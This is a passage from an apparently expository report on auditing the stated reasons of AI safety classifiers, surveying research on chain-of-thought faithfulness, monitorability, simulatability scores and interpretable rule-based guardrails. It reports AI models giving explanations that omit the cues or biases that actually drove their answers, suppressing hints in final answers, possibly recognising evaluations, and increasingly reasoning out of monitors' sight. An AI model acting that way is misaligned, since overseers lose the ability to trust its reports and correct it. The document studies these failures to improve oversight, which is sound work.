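A failed prediction also needs interpretation. If the original request had included a threat against Whitlock, a clause on threats could keep the request blocked after the auditor changed the address. The stated reason would then be incomplete, but clause 4 might still have been enough for a block. In the second step, an edit can change more than the auditor intended. For example, making Whitlock a senator to change her job also makes her a public figure.

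*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a model failing the second step. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone relying on the first explanation, which did not mention sex, would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue straight again.

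For the third step, adding an exception is a more precise test than deleting the clause, because the verdicts should then differ for two people under the same policy. Exceptions may also be harder for the classifier to apply, as YuFeng-XGuard's lower accuracy on amended categories suggests.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes a similar test for image classifiers. The researchers had Google's Gemini generate five policies, from permissive to zero tolerance, with categories that did not appear in the training data. The second policy forbids images that show private identifying information, such as a passport, without the person's consent, but the most permissive policy has no such clause. A classifier that follows its policy should therefore block a plain photograph of a stranger's passport under the second policy and allow it under the most permissive one.

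An auditor of stated reasons would also check that the reason changes with the policy and never cites a deleted clause. As a control, the auditor can change a similar number of words in an unrelated clause. If that also changes the verdict, the classifier may be reacting to any edit to its instructions.

### Cues that the reasons leave out

The fourth step comes from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers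 and never mentioned the pattern.

An operator could create a similar pattern by accident. If a policy's worked examples end in a block whenever they mention an address, the classifier may learn from that pattern instead of the clause.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They added hints to questions and measured how often the models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

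*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size.

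The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The moderator's note in the Whitlock test appeals to authority, so it most resembles the professor hint, which the models acknowledged only about half the time.

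These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures acknowledgement. When Young used keywords and a panel of three other models to judge the same cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. An auditor should therefore choose the cues and the standard for acknowledging them before running the test, and have a person read a sample of the judgments.

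Where the auditor looks for the acknowledgement matters even more. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the general model that OpenAI adapted to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. Either way, an operator who gives auditors a short summary instead of the full reasoning may leave out the acknowledgement, which is the most useful part.

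The source of a cue can also affect whether a model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested as agents were less likely to state that they were acting on a preference when it came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message. They were also less likely to state it when the preference was implied. A classifier that monitors agents may have to read web pages and emails that tools return, so an auditor should plant cues there as well as in the user's request.

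Tests with planted cues may still overstate how faithful a model's reasons are. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study by Chua and Evans (2025) in which reasoning models mentioned planted cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. But its own experiments found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of model for biases the models already had. The paper suggests that a model can recognise a cue in its input more easily than a bias it has learned.

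The "home address" shortcut is a learned bias of this kind, so a classifier could acknowledge every planted note and still never mention the phrase that causes its blocks. The auditor therefore has to use the first two steps to look for the shortcut.

Hint experiments can also overstate unfaithfulness, as Barez and colleagues note, citing a warning from Zaman and Srivastava. A rationale might leave out the moderator's note and still correctly report other facts that contributed to the verdict. That omission would be a serious fault in an audit record, but the rationale would still have some use.

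### Editing the rationale itself

If a classifier writes its rationale before its verdict, an auditor who can edit the rationale can test whether the verdict depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter model wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

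On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On the science questions, then, the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways reasoning might help even if its content didn't matter. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model only needed more computing time, but accuracy did not improve. They had another model paraphrase the reasoning to check whether its exact wording contained hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same.

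Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the reasoning. The Whitlock request is an easy case for most classifiers, so its rationale may have little effect on the verdict. That would fit Na's finding that a newly written rationale rarely changed the verdict.

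An unchanged verdict does not prove that the rationale is false. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see how the model reasoned. If an auditor changes the rationale to call Whitlock a public official and the classifier still blocks the request, it may have ignored the rationale, or it may have reread the request and noticed the mistake, as a good classifier should.

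Models sometimes correct themselves without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculated one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter version of the mistake test, in which the researchers corrupt one step and remove everything after it, so the model has no later steps in which to repair the error.

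Newer models may depend on written reasoning even less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested frontier models, the most capable ones, and published results on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In particular, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

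OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and some changes in architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. These findings are about general models, but many safety classifiers are built on them. A classifier built on a newer model is therefore likely to give more verdicts that do not depend on its written rationale.

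### A score for how much a reason helps

Not all the evidence on written reasons is negative. Mayne and colleagues object that hint experiments look only for failures and that the hints will stop working as models improve. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on similar inputs, a property called simulatability.

Their measure needs two models. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer. The predictor then sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and guesses how the reference model will answer the new one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If Acc is the share of correct guesses, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

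NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

The score is the improvement due to the explanation divided by the largest possible improvement. A score of 1 means the explanation made every guess correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

Suppose an auditor writes 100 edited versions of the Whitlock request. Without the stated reason, the predictor guesses the classifier's verdict correctly on 70 of them. With the reason, it is right on 80. Then

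NSG = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

so the reason removed a third of the errors. If the classifier actually reacts to the phrase "home address", the sentence about clause 4 might lead the predictor to expect that the question about the tax office will pass. With enough such edits, the number of correct guesses could fall from 70 to 60, for an NSG of −0.33. The score therefore catches a reason that is convincing but false, provided that the edits include requests on which clause 4 and the phrase lead to different verdicts.

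The auditor should also avoid edits that are too easy to predict. If the predictor is already right on 97 of 100 requests, one more correct guess gives the same score of 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The second question in each pair usually came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five models served as predictors. They call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five to the wrong answer. These are the results for the ten models for which they report both measures:

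| Model | Correct guesses without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
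| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest level of ability, size made no consistent difference. A score of 100% was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor could have scored at most 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B.

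A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger, so Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some information about themselves that an outsider cannot get from their inputs and outputs.

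This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some real information, but the effect is small. The GPT-5 models, for example, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, explanations from a writer with no access to the model's internal states provided about nine tenths of the benefit. RealGuard's decoder showed a similar pattern, so NSG needs the same kind of control. The auditor should also score an explanation written by an outside model that knows the verdict, and credit the classifier only for how much its own explanation improves on that score.

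Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. A reason that only led them to think small edits rarely matter might have helped too.

An average across tasks can hide poor results on some of them. The average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but 6.0% on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. On those dilemmas, several models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Applying a safety policy often requires moral judgment, so it would be risky to assume a classifier's reasons are as useful as the diabetes result suggests.

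### Training models to report what moves them

Developers can try to train models to give reasons that pass these tests. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model on a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the first run and predicted the first model's answer in the second. When the prediction was wrong, the first model tried to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator would predict correctly. Training then made the successful rewrites more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

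They scored how well a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the influence of a cue:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor identifies as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. A model that always cited the cue as an influence would have perfect recall but no specificity, so its score would be zero. Both measures also matter in the auditor's fourth step, because if a classifier mentions every moderator's note, its reasons don't show which notes changed its verdict.

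The training raised the monitor's performance on cues by about 35 points, but the model still followed the cues. A classifier trained this way might still follow the moderator's note, but it would be more likely to mention the note in its reason. The improvement did not extend to cues that push a model away from an answer instead of towards one. With more general edits to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, so an auditor should test it with cues unlike those in the training data.

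Another approach is to train a model on preferences that the researcher already knows. Hase and Potts describe work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, such as choices between hypothetical flats. Plunkett and colleagues concluded that models can describe the processes that drive their decisions, and that training improves these descriptions.

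When a classifier's preferences are known, testers can compare its stated reason with a correct answer, which most tests lack. But a developer does not know which preferences an ordinary classifier has learned, so cannot train it directly to report them. The developer would have to teach it to report preferences deliberately given to it and hope that the skill extends to ones nobody intended, such as the "home address" shortcut.

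### How many checks are enough

Suppose an auditor draws 300 reasons at random, runs the four steps on each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n random checks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, this gives

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A classifier with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 checks only about one time in 20, so 300 passes give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n checks without a failure is about 3/n, so the auditor would need about 3,000 checks without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

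This limit holds only if the four steps catch every unfaithful reason. If they catch only half, the failure rate could be as high as about 2% even after the same 300 passes. The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole, so an auditor who wants the same assurance for each of the 46 sections in HaloGuard's policy would need 300 checks per section, or 13,800 in total.

The fourth step needs more attempts than this suggests, because a cue that leaves the verdict unchanged does not test the reason. The cues that Hase and Potts kept for testing changed one model's answers on a standard set of exam questions only 16% of the time. At that rate, an auditor would need almost 1,900 attempts to get 300 useful cases, and more if cues change newer classifiers' verdicts less often.

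These figures don't cover users who deliberately look for a failure. Suppose that one request in 10,000 hides its purpose in an elaborate story, and that the classifier's reasons for such requests are always false. A random sample of 300 requests would contain none of them about 97% of the time. Even if the auditor knew about them, they would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so the 1% limit could still be correct.

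An attacker can also try many rewordings of a request. If each had an independent 1% chance of getting a false reason, 300 rewordings would give the attacker a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real attackers can do better by learning from each response.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures average behaviour, so it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also occasionally saw signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated, which could make test results differ from ordinary use. An auditor can partly address these problems by making disguised and adversarial test requests look like real traffic, and by sampling them and reporting their failure rate separately. But that rate covers only the kinds of attack the auditor thought to include.

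## Building a classifier whose reasons are its computation

A lender that uses a scorecard can read each factor's points off the calculation that produced the decision. A safety classifier can work the same way if learned models answer a few narrow questions about the request and a visible rule or weighted sum turns their answers into a verdict. The stated reason is then a report of that calculation.

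### A scorecard for clause 4

Suppose the operator extends clause 4 to all contact details and exempts people who have agreed to share theirs. A user writes, "When can I reach Dana Whitlock at the Mill Road clinic? She told me to get in touch." Learned models answer three questions about each request with scores from 0 to 1, and the classifier blocks the request if the scores total more than 1.5.

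| Question | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for contact details | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Subject is a private person | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Consent is shown | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Total | | | 2.1 |

The classifier blocks the request. Its stated reason is that the user wants a private person's contact details and that the signs of consent do not outweigh this. This reason exactly matches the calculation but is wrong about the request, because the user only wanted to know Whitlock's office hours. If the score for "asks for contact details" had been 0.3, the total would have been 0.3 and the request would have passed.

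The opaque part is now how the model answers each narrow question. Nobody knows why the model gave 0.9 for contact details, though the words "get in touch" may have caused it. This is still an improvement, because the user can now dispute one plain statement, and a reviewer can check that statement against the request without access to the model.

If the model reacts to the phrase "home address", the record will be visibly wrong for the question about the tax office but will look correct for the original Whitlock request. An auditor therefore still has to test each question with edited requests.

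A reader can also find a mistake in the visible weights before anyone sends a request. Clause 4 applies only if the user wants contact details and the subject is a private person, but a high score for contact details alone passes the threshold. The classifier would therefore block a request for the clinic's phone number. No one could find this fault by reading the millions of weights in an ordinary classifier.

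### Rules that combine uncertain answers

A logical rule can require both conditions. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built a system of this kind that checks a request together with the chatbot's draft reply. For each condition, a language model estimates how likely "True" and "False" are as the next word, and the system computes

score = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts, then applies the rules. If a rule has two conditions, ProbLog treats them as independent and multiplies their scores. The system acts when a rule's result exceeds 0.5.

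One failure involved a request about obtaining another person's official record, which the test set labels unsafe. The language model scored "the request is harmful" at only 0.060 and "the reply is harmful" at 0.107. The product was 0.006, so the system kept the reply, which directed the user to the appropriate government office. An ordinary classifier would have given only a verdict, but with these scores Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the logic worked and the scores were wrong. They suggest adding conditions about third-party records and authorisation. They also concede that the reply was arguably safe, in which case the label was wrong.

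The scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. Multiplying them can make this worse. If clause 4 had three conditions and each scored 0.75, the result would be 0.42 and the request would pass. Multiplying is correct if the conditions are independent, but a single model scores all of them from the same text, so its errors probably coincide.

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, started from existing classifiers' scores for categories of harm. They added weighted rules such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe". The system considers every combination of true and false labels, and for each combination μ it computes

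F(μ) = (probability of μ from the scores) × exp(total weight of the rules μ satisfies)

The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total F that belongs to combinations labelled unsafe.

Suppose the scores are 0.8 for "privacy" and 0.4 for "unsafe", and the only rule, "privacy implies unsafe", has a weight of 2. The combination "privacy but not unsafe" breaks the rule, so the system leaves its probability at 0.48 and multiplies the probabilities of the other three combinations by e², or about 7.4. After normalization, the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.4 to 0.68.

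Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but it offers little that could serve as a reason. "Privacy" is a category, not a condition of clause 4. The initial score for "unsafe" comes straight from a learned classifier, so part of the verdict enters the calculation unexplained. Islam and Surdeanu object that manually defined categories make R²-Guard slow and hard to scale, and limit its explanations. However, the rules themselves added only 0.01 to 0.11 seconds to the underlying classifiers' running time.

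### Adding up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, asked what would happen if a chatbot complied with a request. One trained model lists the people and groups affected, the actions that might harm them, and the effects of each action, with ratings for likelihood, severity and immediacy. Another lists benefits in the same way. The system then computes

harmfulness = Σ (action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × immediacy weight)

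where the sum covers every effect and benefits count as negative. The researchers fitted the 28 weights to 500 labelled requests.

In the fitted weights, a benefit counts only about 7.6% as much as a harm, and unlikely harms count for almost nothing. An operator who disagrees can change these weights without retraining the models that write the lists.

But the sum has too many terms to serve as a notice. For a harmful request, the system lists an average of 15 affected parties, and its other averages imply about 200 harmful effects and about 200 benefits. The operator would have to pick out a few, and so would face the lender's problem of choosing the principal reasons.

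The length of the list may also depend on whether the model has already classified the request as harmful. The lists average 15 affected parties for harmful requests and 10 for harmless ones. Harmful requests may affect more people, but a model that reacted to a single phrase could also raise the total by listing more victims, without writing anything false. The 126 people who rated the lists mostly found the entries plausible, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. Li and colleagues warn that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions, partly because some values can't be measured on a common scale.

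### Accuracy, speed and resistance to attack

These are the main comparisons with more ordinary methods. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarises a classifier's precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

| System and measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R²-Guard, average AUPRC | 0.869 | 0.772 (LlamaGuard) |
| R²-Guard, harmful requests flagged under attack | 98.6% | 61.9% (LlamaGuard) |
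| R²-Guard, time per request | 1.35 s | 1.34 s (LlamaGuard) |
| SafetyAnalyst, average F1 | 81.2 | 71.7 (WildGuard) |
| SafetyAnalyst, F1 on adversarial requests | 79.6 | 85.5 (WildGuard) |
| SafetyAnalyst, time per request | 6.12 s | 0.22 s (WildGuard) |
| PL-Guard, harmful requests answered | 0.5% | 6.0% (language model as judge) |
| PL-Guard, harmless requests refused | 14.4% | 5.2% (language model as judge) |
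| PL-Guard, time per request including replies | 30 s | 33 s (language model as judge) |

A classifier can evidently show its calculation without losing accuracy, but some of these leads are weaker than they look. R²-Guard combines several classifiers with rules. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers without the rules gave an AUPRC of 0.816 and caught 74.7% of the attacks, so the rules account for only part of R²-Guard's advantage. The attack test also contained only harmful requests, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

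WildGuard beat SafetyAnalyst on four of the six test sets. SafetyAnalyst's higher average comes mainly from the largest set, which contained over half of the requests and included languages that WildGuard performed poorly on. GPT-4, with no training specific to the task, scored 81.6. Both 2024 studies used classifiers available at the time, so they do not show how the design compares with the best current ones.

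### When software can look up the answers

The uncertain answers disappear if software can look up the facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) does this for AI agents that act through tools, such as an airline's booking system. Before the system goes into use, a language model translates each policy clause into candidate rules. Once it is in use, a simple program checks the rules before each action, relying only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's claims. For example, if a clause forbids changes to basic economy bookings, the program looks up the cabin class and refuses the change if the booking is basic economy. Each rule keeps the exact wording of its clause, so the program can cite it in a refusal.

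The share of the agent's changes to records that broke the encoded clauses fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulated airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. The decisions take microseconds. On 16 banking tasks with no attacks, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

Most of the danger lies in translating clauses into rules. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37% had defects that software could detect from the rule and the list of tools. One candidate for the shop blocked every tool until the customer's identity was confirmed, including the tools that confirm it. This automatic check cannot establish that a rule means the same as its clause. In a telephone company's policy, a clause that required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu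 and colleagues found the error by replaying earlier successful conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, each with a faithful reason, even though the rule misstated the policy.

The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose an agent can look up staff records at Whitlock's clinic. A rule that forbids releasing an address when the record is marked "private" allows the release if the record is unmarked, whereas a rule that requires recorded consent blocks the release if the consent entry is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to write clauses about confirmation and authorisation as requirements rather than prohibitions.

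This approach covers actions but not what a chatbot may say. Even for actions, some similar systems depend on a learned model's answers. VeriGuard, for example, formally verifies its policy code but uses a language model at each check to match the agent's data to the code.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call the general design a concept bottleneck model. One network scores concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and another predicts a label, such as the species of bird, from those scores. A user can correct a concept's score and get a new prediction (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Changing 0.9 to 0.3 in the office-hours example is such a correction.

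However, a concept score can convey more than whether the concept is present. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images that included neither digit. The right answer was always no, so the two concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the scores got 69% right, compared with an expected 50%. The scores reflected how each image differed from the others, and the second network learned to use this.

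This is called information leakage. In a safety classifier, the score for "private person" might be 0.81 when a request is polite and 0.84 when it is threatening. If the final stage learned to use that difference, the record would list Whitlock's privacy as the reason for the verdict even though the user's tone had decided it.

Leakage can be severe when developers train both stages together. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used a label that depended on three facts but gave the model named concepts for only two. A predictor given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model with both stages trained together scored 0.999, so its scores for the two named concepts must also have carried information about the third fact.

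Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the hidden information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the data. A handwritten rule gives further protection because it isn't trained, so it can't learn what the small differences mean.

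An auditor can also measure leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, ĉ is the set of scores and H is the remaining uncertainty. In practice, the auditor could train one predictor of the classifier's verdicts on the yes-or-no answers and another on the full scores as well. If the second is clearly more accurate on new requests, the scores are carrying something that their names do not cover.

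Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because a list of concepts is rarely complete. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage was 47.6% accurate, while one with an extra unnamed channel reached 73.3%. With suitable training, the leaky model still responded properly when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that its partial explanations remain useful, and that a model without leakage would make many more mistakes without explaining any more.

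That is a good argument for identifying birds, but an auditor needs to know about the missing part. Under US credit law, a lender cannot omit a principal reason just because its list had no name for it. If the unnamed channel adds to the score separately, the operator can report its contribution, for example as "unnamed factors: +0.6". The auditor can then count the verdicts that would change without it. If there are many, the named reasons are not enough to audit the classifier.

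### Vague terms and unlisted harms

Policies often use words such as "reasonable". If clause 4 allowed users to get an address when they had a reasonable need for it, no list of simpler questions would settle every case. The operator can keep "has a reasonable need" as one question and give it to a learned model or a person. The record then shows which step relied on judgment. But if most verdicts under the clause depend on that question, the design offers little more than an ordinary classifier.

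Splitting up the rest of a policy still seems worthwhile. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 15 models on policies supplied with the request and found them far from reliable when rules depended on one another or defined new concepts. Judging one rule at a time improved the results. But more detail does not always help. When Chatterji and colleagues increased the number of conditions from 4 to 16, harmful answers fell from 2.0% to 0.5% of 200 harmful requests, a difference of three cases, and 24 conditions brought no further gain.

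For some policies, no guardrail can be perfect either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that whether a perfect guardrail can exist depends on the policy and on which texts the main model can produce. A program can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed set of phrasings. For some other policies, if the model can produce any text, every guardrail gets infinitely many verdicts wrong. The result sets no minimum for the average error, so a guardrail may still be accurate in ordinary use. But "never mention a home address" is much easier to enforce exactly than a rule about what a request means, which is awkward for this design.

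Fixed questions can also miss new kinds of harm. Suppose a user asks, "When does Dana Whitlock usually leave the clinic alone?" The scorecard might give 0.1 for contact details, 0.8 for a private person and 0 for consent. The total is 1.1, so the request passes. An ordinary classifier might have recognised the threat.

Kang and Li showed that R²-Guard can cover a new category if developers add a classifier and some rules, without retraining the rest, but someone first has to notice that the category is missing. *ProGuard* (2025) presents a model that judges whether a harm falls outside its existing categories. *ConceptGuard* (2025) looks for useful concepts among a language model's internal patterns, although most of the patterns examined rarely became active. Either method could suggest questions to add. But a finding that content is "harmful in some unlisted way" cannot justify a block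 under the policy, because it doesn't identify a clause the content violates.

### An opaque classifier that can only escalate

An operator could have an opaque classifier screen every request and escalate suspicious ones to a system with visible rules, which alone could issue a final block. This would also save time. If WildGuard screened every request and SafetyAnalyst's calculation ran only on the 2% that WildGuard escalates, the average time would be about 0.34 seconds instead of 6.12.

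Some escalated requests will break no rule, so they must pass. The question about when Whitlock leaves work could be one of them, which is a serious drawback of this arrangement. The operator can have people review such cases and write the missing clauses. If the operator holds a request during the review, it should tell the user that the request is awaiting review, not that the request breaks clause 4.

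Enforcement can be unfair even when every block has an accurate reason. Suppose the opaque classifier escalates requests in one dialect twice as often as equivalent requests in another. Speakers of the first dialect will receive more blocks, all correct under the rules, while other users' violations pass. The stated reason explains why a request failed the rules but not why the system applied them to that request, so the operator also has to record the screening score.

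When a request is never escalated, the system applies no rule, so there is no rule-level justification to give. The operator should record "screening score 0.12, below the escalation threshold of 0.30; no clause checked", with the version of the screening classifier, rather than "complies with clause 4", which would be untrue. The user who got an answer is unlikely to ask for this record, but Whitlock might if a stranger arrived at her door, and so might an auditor investigating how the stranger found her.

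That record shows what the system did, but not how well the screen catches violations. To estimate how many it misses, the operator can run a random sample of the unescalated requests through the rules. Suppose the screen escalates 20,000 of a million requests, the operator samples 3,000 of the rest, and the rules would have blocked 6 of them. This suggests that about 1,960 violations passed unchecked, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from 700 to 4,300. The estimate also leaves out any violation that the rules would have missed.

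## Auditing a classifier whose reasons cannot be trusted

Suppose an auditor draws 400 blocked requests at random, and reviewers who know the policy conclude that 30 should have passed. The error rate in the sample is 7.5%, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 10%. If the classifier cites a clause for every block and the citations are faithful, the auditor can sort the 30 mistakes by clause. If 24 fall under clause 4, the problem is mostly confined to that clause, and the operator can reword it or retrain the classifier on harmless requests about addresses. If the repair removes all 24 mistakes, the error rate among the remaining blocks falls to 1.6%.

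Without faithful citations, the auditor knows the error rate but not what causes the errors. The 30 mistakes could come from one misread clause, a shortcut that affects several clauses, or unrelated errors, and each would need a different fix.

Untrustworthy reasons do the most harm when the auditor is looking for a misapplied clause, because that search depends on sorting the mistakes by reason. A reviewer correcting a single case can still overturn the block using the request and the policy, but can't tell the user how to avoid the next block or tell the operator who else was affected. Certification that covers only verdicts is affected least, although the auditor can no longer predict mistakes on new kinds of request. An auditor who knows that the phrase "home address" causes blocks can foresee trouble if a tax office adopts the chatbot, but can't foresee it from an error rate of 7.5%.

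### Reviewers who read the reason first

A convincing false reason can also distort the measured error rate, because reviewers may believe it. In the experiment closest to this situation, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people judged whether tweets were hateful after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They found the explanations fluent, persuasive and logically sound, but were misled into misclassifying roughly 20% of the tweets, judging some hateful tweets not hateful and some harmless ones hateful.

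*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies also found that people who receive long written explanations often believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

Newer results are less alarming. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appear to describe the same fact-checking experiment, in which explanations did not make people follow wrong advice more often. The explanations cited specific evidence and showed how it supported the AI system's conclusion, which may have made errors easier to spot. But *Show me the evidence* warns that explanations that quote evidence selectively could be highly persuasive.

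In a third experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them), and overriding wrong advice is the reviewer's main job in an audit.

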